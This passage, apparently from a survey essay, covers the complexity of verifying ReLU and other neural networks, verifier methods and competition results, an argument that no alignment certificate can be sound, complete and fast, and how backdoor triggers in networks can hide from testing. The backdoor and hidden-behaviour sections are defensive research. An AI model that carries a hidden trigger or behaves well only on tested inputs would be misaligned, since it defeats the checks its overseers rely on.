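One might hope that only elaborate networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange proved otherwise, showing that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A short construction shows why one layer is enough. For the formula above, with inputs between 0 and 1, let

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1).

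Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so the network has eight hidden units in one layer. The absolute values add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the fourth term lowers the output exactly when the first clause is false, and the fifth does the same for the second clause. The output therefore reaches 1.5 only at a satisfying assignment, such as (1, 1, 1), while (1, 1, 0) gives 0.5. The same construction works for every 3-SAT formula. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative number and one positive number.

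In both constructions, the layers get wider as the formula grows. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which each hidden layer has only a few units but there can be any number of layers. With a single input between 0 and 1, reachability takes polynomial time at width 1, because the network can compute only a monotone function with few straight pieces. This is still true if the output is fed back as the input for a limited number of rounds. At width 4, reachability is NP-complete. Widths 2 and 3 are open, though width 3 is NP-complete if inputs are restricted to those that encode truth assignments.

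Bournez and colleagues encode a whole assignment as one number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so that (1, 1, 0) becomes 1/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 23/64. The network extracts the first digit with a function that equals 1 up to ½, equals 3 from ¾ onwards, and is linear in between, where no encoded assignment falls. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit leaves 4 · 23/64 − 1 = 7/16, which encodes the remaining digits, 1 and 3. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the function would have to jump from 0 to 1 at ½, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. A second number records which clauses have failed, and a third unit does the intermediate arithmetic. At width 4, the extra unit carries an error signal that flags inputs encoding no assignment.

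This result depends on very precise arithmetic. The construction sets a constant ε to 4 to the power −(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). For the small formula above, that is 2⁻⁵². For 100 variables and 400 clauses, it is about 2 to the power −481,000, which would take almost half a million bits to store as a fixed-point number. If the single input is a 16-bit number, it has only 65,536 possible values, so exhaustive search is easy. The result therefore has little bearing on narrow networks on ordinary hardware.

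Low precision does not help with wide networks, however. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that reachability is still NP-complete when a network stores and computes everything in rounded numbers. The 3-SAT construction needs only simple constants such as ½ and 1, and enough bits to count the clauses, so 12 bits are enough for 4,000 clauses.

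Alsmann and colleagues also corrected a common reading of a 2021 result by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, who showed that a verification problem for rounded networks is PSPACE-hard. Many readers concluded that rounding makes verification harder. But the problem differed from the usual one in two ways: its specifications could refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, and the bit-width of the arithmetic was part of the problem's input. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty mostly to the richer specifications, but their own results show that both changes are necessary for it. With specifications about individual bits but a network that is already in rounded form, the problem is NP-complete. When the bit-width is a separate input, the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write but requires arithmetic on million-bit numbers, which makes the problem much larger than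 its description. This doesn't happen with a network that runs on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Random noise in the weights does not make exact verification easy either, according to a 2026 proof by Mojtaba Soltanalian that Wurm cites.

### How quantifiers determine the difficulty

Engineers ask about more than reachability, and Wurm gives a simple rule for working out how hard their other questions are. It uses a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 about statements concerning real numbers. These statements may use addition, comparison and multiplication by known constants, but they may not multiply two unknowns. Sontag showed that the difficulty of deciding them depends on their quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". Deciding statements that begin with "there is" and use no other quantifier is in NP, and deciding those that begin with "for every" and use no other is in coNP.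 One switch between the two quantifiers moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

This language can express ReLU units, because y = max(0, z) means "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". One such statement per unit describes the whole network. An analyst can therefore write out a property and use its quantifiers to find an upper bound on its difficulty. Proving that the problem is that hard takes a separate reduction.

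| Property | Question | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Is there an allowed input whose output is in the given set? | NP-complete |
| Robustness | Does every input close to a given one get the same classification? | coNP-complete |
| Equivalence | Do two networks give the same output for every input? | coNP-complete |
| Monotonicity | For every input, does raising one particular coordinate never lower the output? | coNP-complete |
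| Hidden triggers | Is there a patch, made from a finite set of values, that forces one classification for every input? | Complete for the second level |
| Faulty weights | Are there weights within given tolerances, and an allowed input, that lead to an unsafe output? | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The 3-SAT network also shows that the coNP problems in the table are hard. If its output is M(x), one more unit can compute g(x) = max(0, M(x) − (m − 1)). This is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 otherwise, so checking whether the new network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring, for example, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. To show that monotonicity is hard to check, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0,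 g(x) − t), which falls as t rises if g(x) is above 0 for some x. For robustness, the network classifies an input by whether M(x) exceeds m − ½. At (½, …, ½), M is 0, and changing each coordinate by at most ½ can change the classification only if the formula is satisfiable.

The problem of faulty weights is harder for a different reason. In the other problems the weights are known constants, so the network never multiplies two unknowns together. If the weights are uncertain, it does, and Sontag's theorem no longer applies. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two uncertain weights, p and then q. The result is pq, and a specification can require it to equal 1. Wurm combines such equations with sums to encode a problem that is complete for the existential theory of the reals. The faulty-weights problem is this hard even for networks with no activation function, for which linear programming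 answers the usual verification questions in polynomial time.

The problem remains hard even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows. However, the proof requires some uncertain weights to appear in two places in the network, as weights do in image-processing networks that apply the same filter across a picture. It is not known whether the problem is as hard when every weight appears only once. This matters to someone certifying a network for analogue chips, whose weights drift, or for memory that may suffer faults, but not to an engineer who can rely on the stored weights.

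### Smooth activation functions

Sontag's theorem also requires activation functions made of straight pieces. Many networks instead use smooth ones, such as tanh or the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and for these it isn't clear that a bound on the forward pass makes verification decidable at all. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They proved that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if some algorithm can decide the truth of first-order statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open when the paper was written. According to Wurm, reachability with the usual sigmoidal functions is at least as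 hard as the existential theory of the reals.

Smooth networks are an exception to the argument that a fixed size guarantees decidability, but only in exact arithmetic. Isac and colleagues note that reachability is NP-complete again if the answer may be off by a small tolerance. Rounding has a similar effect, because it makes the sigmoid an ordinary circuit and leaves the network with finitely many possible inputs. On real computers, the problem for smooth networks is therefore decidable, though intractable in the worst case.

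### Approximate answers

In general, estimating the maximum of a network's output is as hard as computing it exactly, even though a good estimate may be all an engineer needs. The maximum of g above is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and 1 if it is satisfiable. An algorithm that always came within some fixed factor of the maximum, or within less than ½ of it, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

The last unit of g is partly responsible, because it turns a difference of one clause into the difference between 0 and 1. Without it, the maximum output is the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can be true together. Estimating the maximum of M to within a factor better than 7/8 is therefore NP-hard. Bournez and colleagues used the same theorem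 to prove a similar result for narrow networks.

Good estimates are hard to compute even for a much simpler kind of network. Such a network can be built from a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining some of them. Each point i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Each absolute value is max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ), so the network has one hidden layer with two units per edge, and every weight is 1, −1 or 0. Its largest output equals the graph's maximum cut, which is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the points are split into two.

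The conclusion that this output is hard to estimate is inferred from several separate results, which need checking in turn. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the points into two groups, and the output counts the edges between them. The largest output is therefore at least the maximum cut. It is also no larger, because when all inputs but one are fixed, the output is a convex function of the remaining input and so is largest at one end of the interval. One can therefore move the inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time without lowering the output. The two maxima are thus equal, and any estimate of one is an estimate of the other.

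In the 2000s, Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that approximating the maximum cut to within a factor better than about 0.878 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from those in which hardly any can. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Estimating the largest output of these networks to within a factor better than about 0.878 is therefore NP-hard. Without the conjecture, the best known threshold was 16/17, or about 0.941.

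This limits how tight an upper bound a verifier can guarantee. Since each |xᵢ − xⱼ| is at most 1, the output is at most the number of edges. This bound is never more than twice the true maximum, because every graph has a cut containing at least half its edges. An algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s gives a bound at most about 14 per cent too high. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller margin on every graph. A fast, sound verifier will therefore fail to certify some true statements about these networks, even when the output stays well below the limit.

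### Networks and loop-free programs

A neural network's forward pass is a program without loops, with one line for each multiplication, addition or comparison. A tool that could verify every loop-free program quickly could therefore verify every network quickly.

The translation also works in the other direction. A loop-free program whose variables have a fixed number of bits can be written as a circuit, and ReLU units can reproduce each gate. For inputs u and v that are 0 or 1, NOT u is 1 − u, u AND v is max(0, u + v − 1), and u OR v is 1 − max(0, 1 − u − v). Sälzer and Lange's component keeps the network's inputs at 0 or 1. The network may be much larger than the program, since multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes several thousand gates, but the increase is polynomial. So in the worst case, a network is about as hard to verify as a loop-free program of similar size. Bournez and colleagues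 make the same comparison for narrow networks, treating the width as the number of values a program keeps in memory and the depth as the number of operations it performs.

By this measure, networks are also no harder to verify than ordinary code with the same limits. Loops make programs harder to verify. Unrolling a short program whose loop runs 2ⁿ times produces an exponentially large circuit, and if the number of iterations is unlimited, the problem is undecidable. Fixing a network's size removes these difficulties, but the difficulty of checking all the inputs remains, as it does for a loop-free program.

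### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies these results to AI safety. It argues that no procedure for examining AI systems and classifying them as aligned or unaligned can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time) all at once. Any two of these are possible together. Exact solvers such as Reluplex are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Tools that track ranges through the layers are sound and fast but reject some safe networks. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but not sound.

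One of Agarwal's two reasons why no procedure can be all three is computational. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and for systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision fall under the first result, not the second, so on this view the bounds make verification intractable rather than impossible.

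The other reason is statistical. A fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them. But the proof covers only procedures that run the system on chosen inputs. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests that miss this interval can't distinguish them. However, anyone who can read θ, the classifier's only parameter, can tell immediately whether the classifier is aligned.

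If P = NP, this second barrier would disappear for procedures that read the weights, although Agarwal claims it would remain. Problems in coNP would then also have polynomial-time algorithms, and one of these could verify any ReLU network against linear limits on its inputs and outputs. The trilemma does not need the statistical argument, because if no sound and complete procedure is fast, no procedure has all three qualities. For procedures that read the weights of ReLU networks, the result therefore depends entirely on P ≠ NP.

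The difficulty also depends on the property. "Outputs 1 on the input 0" is a non-trivial input-output property of networks, and a single forward pass decides it. Fixed-size networks therefore have no counterpart to Rice's theorem under which every non-trivial property is hard to decide. Agarwal excludes such cases by assuming that no finite set of inputs can settle whether a system is aligned. The paper relies on a hardness proof for linear specifications.

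The trilemma implies little about any single network. If P ≠ NP, a sound and fast procedure must reject some safe networks, but a given network may not be one of them. For example, if the last layer caps the output at 1, a proof that the output never exceeds 1 needs only that layer. Other safe networks may have no short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If they are right, under any fixed system for writing and checking proofs, the shortest safety proofs for some networks grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

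An engineer who builds a network doesn't have to accept one of those. She can redesign or retrain it until a sound and fast verifier certifies it, though this may reduce its performance. It doesn't matter to her that the verifier would reject other safe networks. Completeness matters more to an auditor, who has to judge whatever networks other people submit.

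## The view that worst-case results say little about networks in use

Chip designers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to decide whether formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables can be true. This problem is NP-complete, and a SAT solver needs exponential time on some formulas, but rarely on those that come from real circuits. Many people who build verifiers for neural networks expect something similar. They accept the proof that verification is coNP-complete, but point out that it relies on networks built to encode hard formulas, while their users want to verify networks trained to do a job.

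Whether they are right depends on what verifiers can actually prove, and that depends on how verifiers work.

### Interval bounds, linear bounds and branching

Most verifiers begin by looking for a counterexample, since finding one settles the question. They start from random allowed inputs and repeatedly change each one slightly to move the output towards the unsafe set. If this search fails, they try to prove that no counterexample exists.

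Take the network

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this from the weights.

Tracking the range of each unit, as in the first section, gives interval bounds. Both sums lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to rule out 1.6 because it adds the two units' maximum outputs, which occur at different inputs, x = 1 for the first unit and x = −1 for the second.

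Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives a tighter bound. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Linear bounds often make the split unnecessary. Instead of a range for each unit, the verifier keeps a linear formula in the inputs that the unit's output can't exceed, and another that it can't fall below. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formulas that CROWN, the most widely used method of this kind, applies to ReLU units. Suppose a unit's sum z can be anything from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The graph of max(0, z) then lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, so

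max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting.

For the lower bound, any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN chooses λ by a fixed rule, while a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts it separately for each unit to get the tightest bound. The two-unit network from the first section, y = h₁ − 2h₂, shows how the choice of λ affects the result. With s = x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 2, the first unit outputs s and the second outputs at least λ(s − 1), so y is at most s − 2λ(s − 1). If λ is 0 or 1, this shows only that y is at most 2, no better than the interval bound. If λ is ½, s cancels and y is at most 1, so the output never reaches the unsafe value of 1.1.

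Sometimes even the best choice of slopes is not enough. Adding two more units to the absolute-value network gives

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, −2x − 1).

As x goes from 0 to 1 or from 0 to −1, the output rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0. Its maximum is ½, but the best linear bound over the whole range is 1, so the verifier has to split on the sign of x to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. For x between 0 and 1, the second and fourth units are off, and using a slope of ½ in the lower bound for the third gives y ≤ x − ½(2x − 1) = ½. The negative half works the same way.

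Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier computes bounds for the whole set of allowed inputs. If they are too loose, it picks a unit whose sum could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and computes new bounds for each. It drops every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. Once every unit in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the verifier can settle the case exactly. In exact arithmetic the method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, unlike interval or linear bounds alone.

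The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds the conditions from each split directly into the linear bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for every case. It can then bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Another verifier, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds that some combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

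### How the cases multiply

Suppose a network consists of n copies of the four-unit network above, each with its own input, and its output is the sum of theirs. The true maximum is n/2, and the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds n/2 + 0.4. A copy that the verifier hasn't split contributes 1 to the bound instead of ½, so even one unsplit copy raises the bound to at least n/2 + 0.5. The verifier must therefore split every copy in every case, which produces at least 2ⁿ cases, or more than a trillion for 40 copies (160 units).

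Yet this network is easy to verify. The copies don't interact, so one can check each of them separately, which takes 80 cases in total. The exponential running time comes from the method, and a better method can avoid it. Developers have made many such improvements, including cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out whole combinations of unit states at once. If P ≠ NP, no collection of improvements will make every network quick to verify, but these improvements may be enough for the networks that people want to use.

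The worst cases might also be fragile. The simplex method for linear programming needs exponential time on some carefully constructed problems, but its expected time becomes polynomial when a little random noise is added to the numbers, which is a standard explanation of why it works so well in practice. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that networks have no such guarantee unless 3-SAT has a fast randomised algorithm, which most theorists think impossible. The proof starts from formulas in which either all the clauses can be true together or every assignment makes at least a tenth of them false. It turns each formula into a network whose maximum output differs between the two cases by an amount proportional to the number of clauses, m. Adding random noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias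 almost always changes the output by less than this, and the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average for all such noisy networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

Soltanalian says this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. It does mean that irregular weights alone can't explain why a network is easy to verify.

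### The record in competition

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of networks with properties to check, and the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Each check has a time limit, usually between 20 seconds and a few minutes. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two verifiers disagree, the one reporting that the property fails must produce a valid counterexample.

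α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions (95 per cent) in the main track of the 2025 competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 answers, and PyRAT third with 2,092.

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from 16. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

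| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded 3-SAT formulas) | up to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
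| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much verification methods have improved. Each has 300 ReLU units, far too many to search every activation pattern. When researchers first verified them in 2017, the time per property ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled every property within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

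SAT ReLU bears directly on the dispute, because its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas in much the same way as the NP-completeness proofs do. Four verifiers answered all 100 questions correctly, so networks of the kind that make verification hard in theory can be easy to verify at modest sizes. But the formulas have at most 100 variables, which is tiny for a SAT solver, so the result is little evidence of how the difficulty grows with size.

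The overall percentages also depend on the choice of benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN's 94 per cent success rate is not an estimate for networks in general use. Almost a third of the 2026 questions came from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without that benchmark, the rate falls to 91 per cent. The people who propose benchmarks also choose them with the verifiers in mind. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Other choices made the test harder, such as leaving out CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN could already verify.

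A less selective test of image classifiers gave similar results. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks that their developers had trained to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5 per cent. The share left unfinished ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the six networks.

Failures are much easier to find than to rule out. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without any branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. More elaborate methods matter mainly for proving that a network is safe.

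How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results showing that suitable networks can also approximate a function in a form that interval bounds can handle. However, constructing such a network probably takes exponential effort.

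### How large the verified networks are

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the units fixed on or off. Verifiers also settled every question about networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. α,β-CROWN settled only 62 per cent of the questions about the vision transformers, which are about a thousand times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds are looser for products than for ReLU units.

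Another verifier, ACT, certified all 200 vision-transformer properties, but a program that certified every property could have scored just as well, because the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Incomplete methods can handle larger networks because they compute bounds without branching. By 2021, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, they had handled networks with about a million units in more than thirty layers. Memory is now one of the main limits, since standard verifiers keep all the weights and bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided them between two. Their largest test network had a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, or just over a billion weights. Computing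 linear bounds for this network took 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. The test did not measure whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful.

In deeper networks, dividing the calculation in this way forced Vorobyov and Ilyushin to use interval bounds for some intermediate steps. With six layers of 256 units, this shifted the final bounds by as much as 792, which left them sound but practically worthless. A second method divides only the storage and reassembles each layer when the calculation needs it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. They used this method to complete a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes rather than the weights. Extra processors also do not stop the number of cases from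 growing exponentially.

Open-weight language models had reached a trillion parameters by 2025, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Research on verifying such models has only begun. In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers published a proposal for bounding the values inside large GPT models.

### What the proofs cover

Most of these proofs show that small changes to one input leave the network's answer unchanged. For the vision transformers, each proof shows that one photograph keeps its label if each of its 3,072 colour values changes by at most one step out of 255. Such a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images, far more than anyone could test. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, so covering them all would take at least 10⁵⁹³² proofs. In another benchmark, MetaRoom, the changes come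 from moving a robot's camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to people's concerns about chatbots. One of its networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether the small network gives the same answer for every point in a box that contains several rewordings of the sentence. A proof therefore covers the small network but not the language model that produces the numbers. The property was false in 662 of the 1,080 cases, though some of those counterexamples may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any actual sentence.

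Defenders of the view can reply that many local proofs support a broader claim. One of the networks in Kaulen's test classifies 83.5 per cent of its 10,000 test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent of them α,β-CROWN also proved that no small change alters the answer. About the same share of new images from the same source should have this guarantee, give or take a percentage point. This claim is useful for typical inputs, but it gives no assurance about inputs of a different kind, including ones that an attacker designs from scratch.

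Proofs about all inputs exist for small controllers. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety condition holds for every state of a simulated machine within fixed limits. The machines have two to six state variables, the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and three verifiers settled all 12 questions. The ACAS Xu properties also cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. These successes support the view for networks that have few inputs and whose required behaviour engineers can state precisely, but a general-purpose language model meets neither condition.

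### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Many verifiers assume that networks calculate with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the only whole numbers available just above 16,777,216 are even ones. Consider the network

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

y = h − 16,777,216

with x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 0.5. On a computer that uses this format, h rounds to 16,777,216 and y is 0.

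Trained networks seldom contain such large constants, but smaller errors can matter when an output lies close to the limit. Alsmann and colleagues warn that ignoring rounding has severe consequences. They cite 2021 work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who exploited rounding errors to find inputs that violated robustness guarantees a complete verifier had given for a trained network.

The problem also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. One reason is that rounded sums depend on the order of the additions, which differs between processors. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, a verifier called NNV certified 190 of 200 properties and came first under the strict rule. With the tolerance,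 19 of its certificates counted as errors and it came last. Rounding may not be the only cause, since NNV includes a statistical method that gives probabilistic guarantees.

A tolerance changes the property being checked, so one verifier may correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed version. In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly and checked its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earned its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but doesn't settle what a borderline network really does.

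Verifiers can also account for rounding directly. The usual technique is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the verifier's own rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but they don't make this claim for GPUs. In 2025 it ran without a GPU and settled 78 per cent of the main track's questions, compared with 95 per cent for α,β-CROWN. The two verifiers differ in many other ways, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to rounding.

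An engineer can also account for the network's rounding errors by proving a stricter property that leaves a safety margin. If a unit adds up n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 4,096 products, that is about 0.00024 times the sum. She can add up the effects of these errors through all the layers and require the output to stay at least that far from the limit. This works when the output stays well within the limit, but the margin grows with depth and can become too large to be useful.

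Many networks on phones and small devices calculate with whole numbers. As long as no sum overflows, integer addition gives the same result in any order, so a verifier can model the hardware exactly, though verification is still coNP-complete.

Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN error came on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers want every verifier to eventually supply a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. If that program used exact fractions, it would catch both bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but the proof would still need a margin for rounding in the network itself.

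## The view that learned weights can hide behaviour from any efficient analysis

A verifier needs a property to check, and in the competition the people who proposed the benchmarks supplied one. People who hold the fourth view argue that if a network behaves badly on only a few unidentified inputs, no feasible test or inspection is guaranteed to find them, even if the network is small and its forward pass always finishes.

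### What random tests can find

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit input and misbehaves on exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values. A billion random tests would find that value with probability 10⁹/2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A tester would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ random tests for an even chance of success, which would take about 400 years at a billion tests per second.

This calculation uses only the share of inputs that cause trouble, so it is the same for programs and networks. In a program, the fault might be one line that compares the input with a stored number. In a ReLU network, it takes one unit. With four bits instead of 64, for example,

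h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − 2)

is 1 on the input (1, 1, 0, 1) and 0 on the other fifteen. However, this unit hides its trigger only from people who don't look inside. Anyone who reads the weights can see that the positive ones call for a 1 and the negative one for a 0.

If a system passes n random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After a billion such tests, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail about three times a day. This estimate assumes that the requests resemble the tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that rare inputs become much more common when people deliberately look for them, for example to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

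Wu and Hilton looked for methods better than random sampling at estimating how often a random input makes a particular token a language model's first choice. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method only 65,536 model runs. Some methods used the model's gradients to oversample inputs that favoured the token, then corrected for the oversampling. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to its tail.

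Steering and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and steering generally did best. But steering needs to find at least one example, and gradients lead to one only if inputs that almost match raise the output. They don't in the unit above, whose output stays at 0 until every bit matches. Extrapolation needs no example, but it relies on assumptions about a part of the distribution that nobody has observed.

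### Searching for a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that a particular input pattern, the trigger, sets off. Wurm studied a simple form of trigger detection. The trigger occupies a fixed patch of the input, such as one corner of an image, and each cell of the patch takes a value from a finite list. The problem is to decide whether there is a way to fill in the patch so that the network gives every allowed input carrying it the same chosen classification. By the rule on quantifiers, "there is" followed by "for every" puts the problem at most at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm proved that it is complete for that level.

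His proof uses the network M that counts the true clauses of a formula. Take (p OR q) AND (p OR NOT q), let the patch contain p, and let q be the rest of the input. The network gives the target classification whenever M is below 1.5. If p is 0, the clauses reduce to q and NOT q, which can't both be true, so M never exceeds 1. Every input then gets the target classification, which makes filling the patch with 0 a trigger. If p is 1, both clauses are true and no input gets the target classification. In general, a trigger exists if and only if some setting of the patch variables makes the formula unsatisfiable, and deciding this is already known to be complete for the second level.

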